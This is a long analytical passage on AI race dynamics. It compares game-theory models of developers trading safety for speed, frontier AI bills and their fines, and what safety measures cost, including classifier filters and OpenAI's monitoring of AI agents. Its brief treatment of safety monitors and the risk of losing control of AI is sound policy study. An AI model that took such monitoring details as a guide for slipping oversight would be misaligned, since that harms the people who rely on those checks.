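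The European Union comes closer to requiring a level of safety, since its law obliges developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks as well as report on them. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this group. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies, but does less about a developer that keeps its best model for internal research.

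Internal use is one area where the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a government-licensed verifier, who would report on them at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is lenient in that a model with expected benefits of 100 and expected harm of 90 would meet it even if a safeguard costing 1 would cut the harm to 10. The bill would fine a developer that did not respond to the verifier's recommendations, but it lists no fine for a developer that responds and then does not carry them out.

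Its strongest provision is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model, or its use of one, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Because the order would take effect as soon as the government served it, a developer couldn't discount it as it would a distant fine. But each order would bind only one developer and its associates, so a company that received one would in effect be pausing alone until the Secretary made a separate finding about its rivals.

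Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on a version of the bill that would let stricter state laws stand and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

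The other bill has severe penalties, but it has difficulty defining the offence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose what they call a corporate death penalty, and prison terms similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An American company that expected to be caught would not find any lead worth those penalties. But their summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale may fit this description, and a company that doesn't know whether it is breaking the law can't predict what its rivals will do.

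### The largest fines against a frontier developer's revenue

OpenAI's reported revenue is about $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day and $5.7 million an hour. To compare the fines with the value of a lead, suppose that by skipping three months of safety work, OpenAI would raise its revenue by 10 per cent for one quarter, or $1.25 billion. The 10 per cent is invented.

| Fine | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it | Share of the $1.25 billion gain |
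|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | 0.08% |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | 0.24% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation for 90 days | $90 million | 16 hours | 7% |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order for 90 days | $900 million | 6.6 days | 72% |
| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 120% |

Only the European fine exceeds the gain, and it would deter the company only if the chance of paying it were above 83 per cent. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these provisions yet. The comparison understates the penalties in some ways, because revenue is not profit, a state can count several violations, and executives who defied an American emergency order could go to prison. But a lead may be worth far more than one good quarter. Martin notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing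 to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, and 1 per cent of that is $10 billion. The fines under the two state laws are currently too small to change what a frontier developer gains by defecting, so these laws can influence rivals mainly by making developers' conduct easier to see.

### If the winner takes everything

The Trump administration holds that the country that wins in AI wins everything, so restraint at home exposes the whole country. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September 2026 Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the United States must beat China, and called fears about AI safety "a hoax". The administration has acted on this view. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband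 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's senate majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier developers, and that the bill then died. But the administration has also introduced some oversight. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that Trump had signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

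Trump's two claims, that America must win and that the danger is a hoax, have different consequences for cooperation. Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth *V* and have equal chances of winning if they move at the same speed. If both race, each expects *V*/2 minus *x*, its expected loss from disasters that racing causes. If both hold back, each expects *V*/2 minus *y*, the value of the benefits that arrive late. Mutual restraint is better for both if *x* is larger than *y*, however big the prize is. But if a country that races alone is sure to win, any increase in *V* raises exposure and advantage by half that amount each.

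So the claim that the winner takes everything describes a severe prisoner's dilemma. Someone who believes it, and who also thinks racing is dangerous, should want a reliable agreement with China more than anyone. If the danger is a hoax, *x* is zero and the two countries do better by racing even if they trust each other completely, so there is no cooperation problem to solve. One way to tell which claim an opponent of regulation relies on is to ask whether they would accept limits that China verifiably accepted too.

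The first claim is the harder one to answer. An American law can't make Chinese developers careful, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start its pause whatever other countries did. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but these might take longer to arrange than the lead lasts. People disagree about how much an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers. The objection is much weaker against rules that delay developers only a little. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain how they protect their models from theft, and that protection helps preserve an American lead. A law can also be conditional, with its stricter duties starting only when other countries adopt comparable ones or while the lead is clear, though it would then have the same problems of evidence as contingent commitments.

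China's public response gave little support to either side, because foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun neither offered to match American restraint nor ruled it out. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* adds that the question he was asked also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security. Guo may have been answering that claim more than the call to slow down.

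Mint quotes a harsher editorial in the state-backed Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Trump suggested that people who warn about AI might be serving China's interests. Each side has people who regard a slowdown as a trick that benefits the other, which is a poor basis for trust. But China's cyberspace regulator had also issued an updated safety framework that, Mint reports, stresses the need to monitor whether AI could exceed people's ability to control it. A government that takes this risk seriously has its own reason to prefer mutual restraint, so Beijing probably does not estimate *x* at zero. Executives at Chinese companies have generally not called for a slowdown.

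### What delay costs

Another objection is that slowing AI would delay cures and reduce growth. In the terms above, this would make *y* large, and if *y* is larger than *x*, mutual racing is better than mutual restraint.

Whether rules that delay AI would save lives overall depends heavily on how likely AI is to kill everyone, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that rules delay it by a year. Then 6 million people would die who could have been saved. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.07 percentage points. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent would need to believe only that the extra year removes about 1/140 of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000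 would reject the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. The calculation leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing, and the growth lost to a delay.

The reply to this objection therefore depends on evidence that the danger is real and that the delay would reduce it. A year's delay spent only on paperwork would lead to the same 6 million deaths without saving anyone. Supporters can add that most rules would delay new frontier models, not the use of existing ones, and that some would cause hardly any delay. SB 53, for example, requires a company to publish documents and abide by them, which need not delay a cancer drug.

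The available economic estimates are not good evidence either way. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, calculates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, few of which deal with catastrophic risk.

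### Whether ordinary liability is enough

Opponents of new safety rules can accept that there is a cooperation problem and still think existing law handles it. Product liability already makes companies pay for many kinds of harm, and courts can apply it to new technology case by case, so legislators don't have to guess which precautions will matter in two years. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, drafted a bill along these lines. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would combine transparency about frontier systems with a clearer and stronger common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions. It would also create a three-year "national learning period" to hold off a patchwork of precautionary rules.

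This is a good answer for harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's records. The company can pay, the customer knows whom to sue, and a careless developer loses money whether or not its rivals are careless too. Liability is weakest for the disasters that most worry people who want a pause, because there are limits to what a company can pay and what victims can prove, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue. Ball's transparency duties would make harm easier to prove but wouldn't increase what a company can pay. Three years is also a long time to wait. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

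### Whether incumbents capture the regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. For AI, the fear is that large developers would help write the rules, supply the experts who apply them and later hire the officials. Compliance is also a heavier burden for small companies. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02 per cent of OpenAI's revenue but 3 per cent of the budget of a developer spending $333 million a year on AI. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, similarly said at the December panel that differing state rules could drive smaller services out of some states.

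Regulatory capture would weaken enforcement as well as protect incumbents' profits. A captured regulator would fine favored companies less, so the expected penalty would shrink and defecting would remain as advantageous as it was without the rule, while the public believed that someone was checking. Supporters of regulation should take this risk seriously, because a weak rule that looks strong could leave people less safe than no rule.

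The FRONTIER Act has partial defences. Its audits apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, which exempts most start-ups. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the industry, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out not to be safe enough. But the developer picks its own verifier, and the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over disasters unless they commit wilful misconduct. A lenient verifier would risk its licence but would rarely have to pay for the harm. If a regulator assigned the verifiers, developers could not choose a lenient one.

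Companies can also use their influence to prevent rules. The trade group opposed a broad AI law in Connecticut and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. The group was also not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. Such opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole is eager for regulation because it expects to control it, though a trade group doesn't speak for every frontier developer, and its opposition doesn't prove that the rules are good.

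## What formal models of AI races predict

People who argue over pauses, agreements and laws disagree about which change in a developer's payoffs would make it more careful. A formal model can't settle that, but whoever writes one has to state what winning is worth, who suffers in a disaster and what each developer knows about its rivals. Nobody appears to have fitted the models below to data from AI developers. They are useful for seeing whether a change would make developers more or less careful, and why, but their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates of how dangerous a real race is.

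### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on or respond to. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

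A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The range μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that with a higher μ, firms probably sacrifice a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety.

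Suppose no team knows any capability, not even its own, and all choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice, the gain equals the cost:

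*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if μ/(*en*) is more than 1.

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the safety level. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent risk, and five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent risk. If enmity is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but the risk with five teams is still 60 per cent.

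A race between two teams (μ = 1) can show exposure and advantage in this model. Each team chooses either full safety (cooperating) or a safety level of 0.8 (defecting). A team that defects alone wins 68 per cent of the time.

| Enmity | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Advantage | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.544 | 0.400 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.592 | 0.704 | 0.600 | −0.046 | 0.008 |

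At full enmity, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Halving enmity turns it into a stag hunt, in which a team cooperates if it thinks its rival is more than about 15 per cent likely to do so. Exposure and advantage both rise with *se*/μ, the value of a better chance of winning, and fall with 1/*n*, the added danger to a team that would have won anyway. For a very small cut in safety, both equal *se*/μ − 1/*n* per unit of safety given up.

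Armstrong and colleagues don't think anyone can do much to change μ, which depends mostly on the technology. Enmity is easier to reduce, for example by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. An agreement to share gains with the loser would also reduce enmity, since it makes losing less bad.

Their most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Let the gap between them be Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to go just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it accepted defeat. It accepts defeat only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so that is as much safety as the leader can afford. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 under full enmity therefore runs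 an 80 per cent risk of disaster. Their formulas give these risks for μ = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own. But at the lower enmity, teams that know everyone's capabilities run less risk than teams that know only their own, so telling teams about their rivals can help once they know their own capabilities. Whether it helps also depends on μ. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capabilities and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

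More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only the weak ones cut corners, and with many teams a weak one is unlikely to win. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

### Developers that copy whoever does better

The teams in that model work out their best choice, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers tend to imitate whoever is doing well. It simulates a population of 100 developers, who race in pairs over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost and advances at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and advances at a higher speed *v*, but if it is unsafe in every round, it loses everything with probability *r*. A third type starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. The two rivals share each round's benefit in proportion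 to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize.

With a cost of 1, a benefit of 4 and *v* = 1.5, a single round has the same payoffs as the race experiment described at the start, with exposure and advantage both at 1.4. But in a short race, the prize is worth so much more than the payoffs from the rounds that only the prize matters. If payoffs are scaled so that two safe developers each earn 1 per round from the prize, then *a* = 1. A safe developer always loses to an unsafe one, so *b* = 0. An unsafe developer finishes sooner, so *c* = 2*v*(1 − *r*) and *d* = *v*(1 − *r*). Exposure is therefore *v*(1 − *r*), and advantage is 2*v*(1 − *r*) − 1.

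Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*. Safe behaviour spreads more readily than unsafe behaviour only if the sum of exposure and advantage is negative, which requires *r* to be above 1 − 1/(3*v*). At *v* = 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78.

| Risk of losing everything | Game | Better for the developers | What spreads | Effect of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
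| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe | Safe | None needed |

Han and colleagues call the two middle rows together the dilemma zone. Regulators may face a different task in each. Up to 67 per cent, they have to remove the gain from defecting. Above that, a developer would prefer to match a safe rival, so regulators only have to make it confident that its rival will be safe. Adding developers that copy their rival's last move makes no difference in a short race, because by the time they react the unsafe developer is too far ahead. The dilemma zone grows with more than two developers, since one unsafe developer is enough to win the prize.

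In a long race, each round's earnings matter more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour usually spreads without help. Detection also matters more than in a short race, where it hardly matters because an unsafe developer that is caught loses one round's benefit but not the prize. Suppose a safe rival collects all of the benefit that the unsafe developer loses in that round. With the numbers above, exposure in a single round disappears once the chance of being caught reaches 43 per cent, and advantage disappears at 58 per cent.

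In long races, Han and colleagues find some conditions under which developers are too careful, and recommend encouraging risk there. This advice and the warning that sanctions do harm when *r* is low both depend on measuring welfare as the average of the developers' payoffs. In an extension, a disaster also hurts the other developers in the race, but the average still leaves out the public's losses. A regulator worried about a catastrophe that mostly hits people outside the race would want sanctions at a much lower *r*.

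*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents a later model in which safe developers can punish unsafe rivals or reward safe partners. A punisher slows down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, and loses some speed itself. If both lose the same amount of speed and the punishment stops the unsafe developer completely, punishing can spread throughout the dilemma zone. But the punisher stops too, so nobody reaches the goal. Weaker punishment can also hold back development that was worth its risk. A developer rewards a safe partner by sharing staff or knowledge, which speeds the partner up. This raises *a*, the payoff from mutual caution, and so lowers advantage without slowing development that was worth its risk.

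The same group's *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022) proposes another way to avoid excessive punishment. Developers choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge, and only those that sign and then break it face sanctions. Developers in low-risk areas can decline to sign and keep innovating. The result is encouraging for agreements among companies, as long as someone can detect and punish violations. Most existing AI pledges lack a way to do this.

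### When safety research or cheap computing makes things worse

Developers may respond to safer technology by using it more boldly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

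As an invented example, suppose a state deploys a weak version with a 5 per cent chance of disaster because the powerful version has a 20 per cent chance. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 12 per cent, and the state switches to it, which more than doubles the danger. The rival may now feel it has to take a bigger risk too.

In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above that level the trailing state may hold back, which lowers the total risk. Above about 20 per cent the leader may hold back too, which lowers the risk again. Further safety improvements clearly help only once the technology is safe enough that both states would deploy it anyway. When enmity is high, they reach that point at a lower level of safety,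 so safety research is less likely to raise the risk than when enmity is mild. Lowering enmity never raises the risk in this model.

While this finding concerns the danger of a technology, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the cost of making it safe. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Safety rises with the computing power spent on it at a rate α, and performance rises with its own share at a rate β. But each gain in performance makes a system harder to keep safe, by an amount θ. The paper defines the "safety tax" as the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. A high θ means a high tax.

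If a developer multiplies all its computing power by *k*, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of *k* to the power α − θβ. If α = β = 0.5, doubling all its computing power cuts those odds by about 16 per cent when θ = 1.5 and raises them by about 19 per cent when θ = 0.5. So when developers are alike, cheaper computing makes them less safe if θ is above α/β and safer if it is below. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of safety work in both cases, but when θ is high, developers put too much of the saving into performance.

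Jensen and colleagues also asked which developer a government should subsidise. If it makes computing power cheap enough for one developer, the others can't compete, and the winner can be almost perfectly safe. That result assumes the prize doesn't grow with performance. A modest subsidy can do harm even if it goes to the more cautious developer, because the other cuts corners to keep up and the cautious one may not be able to make up for this. If caution means fearing a disaster more, it is often safer to subsidise the less cautious developer, which is more easily tempted to cut corners. They checked these claims by computing equilibria for many parameter values and did not prove them.

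Scott Alexander hopes that careful companies will get ahead and use their lead for safety. The model supports this hope much better when the lead is very large than when it is small. But the developers in the model care about safety only because a disaster would hurt them, and Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that valued safety for its own sake would behave differently.

### Two states deciding whether to pause

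The question of a moratorium is the subject of a model by philosophers at KU Leuven and staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states either race or pause. Pausing means taking maximum precautions, at some cost in speed, so a pausing state can still win. A racing state that wins loses control of its AI with a probability of 15 per cent, a figure they base on expert surveys. The model has four parameters:

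- the capability gap between the states
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence

Each state has two thresholds for the cost of losing control. Above the lower one it pauses if its rival pauses, which is the point where its advantage reaches zero. Above the higher one it pauses even if its rival races, because its exposure has also reached zero. For evenly matched states, their formulas give these values:

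| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Advantage reaches zero at a cost of | Exposure reaches zero at a cost of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, called Trust. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect the other to do, which is called Safe Harmony. Greater uncertainty has a large effect because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by less.

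The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one developer has a clear lead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because racing gives it the best chance of winning. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both behave alike, Subversion occurs when the cost of losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, thinks Amodei's September essay assumes this fourth outcome, because it proposes that America slow down while chip controls hold China back. Sinha objects that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support his objection, because a wider gap makes the laggard readier to race. But Amodei could reply, using the same formulas, that if the gap in this example doubles, the laggard still races but its chance of winning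 falls from 38 to 8 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls from 5.7 to 1.1 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving towards a moratorium because they increasingly fear losing control. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but they don't estimate how bad any government thinks losing control would be, so we can't tell which side of the thresholds each government is on.

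### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

Both of those models of states end once somebody has won. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge.

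In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at a rate *u* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *w* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, their summary of how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*u* − *w*), firms can't sustain mutual pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*u*, permanent racing can't last, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. Between these thresholds, both racing and pacing can last. This middle range has width (1 − *g*)*w*, so it exists only because a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit.

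Even a very small exposure can lead a firm to race. In one example from the middle band, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that is racing. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down would reduce its earnings by only 1.5 per cent, but the firm races to avoid that loss. It would slow down if it expected the rival to do so too after catching up.

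Delay makes pacing harder to start. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the existing AI stays risky. Secrecy also makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a time *L* gains a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts. In the middle band, firms keep pacing only if *L* is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it.

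### Where the models agree and why they conflict

Three of the models divide races in the same way but measure danger differently. The first row uses new results from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, for players who are either always safe or always unsafe.

| Model | Measure of danger | Only racing lasts | Either can last | Only restraint lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
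| *Falling Behind* | Greatest risk of losing everything | Below 52% | 52% to 92% | Above 92% |
| Roussel and colleagues, first row of their table above | Cost of losing control | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with *u* = 2, *w* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | Effective hazard | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |

As danger grows, advantage disappears before exposure does. That leaves a wide middle range in which developers would keep a safety agreement if they trusted one another but would not be careful alone. By the experiment's figures, both players would be better off safe once the risk can exceed 13 per cent, but mutual safety can't sustain itself until the risk reaches 52 per cent.

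In *Racing to the Precipice*, *Safety Not Guaranteed* and the model by Roussel and colleagues, higher enmity or a larger winner's advantage makes a race more dangerous or restraint harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, two firms gain less from racing together the more a rival's progress hurts them, so they can sustain mutual pacing at a lower hazard. Extra competitors usually add to the danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race in the experiment to more than two companies. With the payoffs used above, a lone safe company earns 0.6 a round against one unsafe rival but loses about 0.43 a round against four. Its exposure falls slightly, from 1.4 to about 1.23, because more unsafe companies share the same benefit.

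The models differ on whether information about rivals makes a race safer. In Armstrong's *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once, so they can respond to news of a close race only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. The results also depend on how likely the better performer is to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, so a small cut in safety can decide a close race. Jensen and colleagues describe a later model in which publishing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Embedded evaluators are therefore a better idea if developers expect several more rounds than if they expect the next model to decide the race.

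Whether a large lead is safe depends on what the laggard can still do. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up never wins when teams know everyone's capabilities, so a larger gap lets the leader be safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can deploy something dangerous at any time. The most dangerous rival is one that is behind but whose technology is good enough to give it a real chance. If enmity is high, that rival gambles, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. A laggard gives up if it is too far behind to have much chance.

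The models reach different conclusions about safety research because they define it differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it makes a powerful technology less dangerous to use immediately, which tempts states to use it and can raise the risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress raises the speed at which firms can advance without any danger, so firms give up less growth by pacing, and pacing is easier to sustain. But when *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes racing itself less dangerous, its firms also become more willing to race. The earlier calculation that shared safety tools lower both exposure and advantage therefore holds only if developers don't use the savings to build something riskier.

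The last assumption is whether one developer's risk adds to another's. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines this for letting AI build better AI, and finds that the same game can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. For example, suppose that going ahead is worth 1 to the developer that does it and causes an expected loss of *h* to each of two developers. If the losses add up, exposure and advantage are both 1 − *h*. At *h* = 0.75 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and at *h* = 1.5 neither developer would go ahead even if the other held back.

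If the danger is the same whether one developer goes ahead or both do, advantage is still 1 − *h*, but exposure is 1 for any *h*, because a developer that holds back faces the whole danger anyway and gets none of the benefit. At *h* = 1.5 this is a stag hunt, and each developer holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Persuading companies that the danger is greater would remove both advantage and exposure if each developer adds its own risk, but here it would remove only the advantage, so a company that expected its rival to go ahead would still follow.

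## What safety costs a developer that pays for it alone

Someone modeling an AI race can choose how much a developer loses by being careful alone. Estimating the real loss requires adding up extra computing power, extra staff, refused customers, products not sold and delayed models. Developers have published reasonable figures for the computing power but hardly any for the rest.

### Filters, monitoring and research

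The best-measured safeguard is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers and block those that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to answer users and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

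A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that needs much less computing. A very light detector monitors the main model's internal activity on every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more computing. When run on real traffic without blocking anything, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of it. It needed less than a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which needed about 50 per cent more than the previous generation. Applying those ratios to the original 23.7 per cent gives the overhead in the table, if the models behind the filters need about the same amount of computing to run.

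| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 0.9% |
| Traffic refused or flagged | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September 2026 alone, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. An overhead of 23.7 per cent would matter in a price war, but one of 0.9 per cent hardly would. So engineers removed most of this part of Anthropic's exposure in a year, without cooperation from any rival.

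Monitoring AI agents costs more than filtering conversations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors, though the figure varies widely by type of work. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations whenever a sufficiently capable model can use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If that share were a quarter, monitoring would add 5 per cent to the total.

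The best figure for safety research comes from Anthropic, which devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research computing to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out. These are conservative counts, because Anthropic classed work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. But they cover only one week at one company, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on people than on computing.

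Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" in its prospectus but did not disclose what it spends on safety research. Salaries are probably not the main expense. At the end of November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 engineers to safety and related teams. If each cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, 100 of them would cost $200 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. The capability work they would otherwise have done may be worth much more.

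### Customers who go elsewhere

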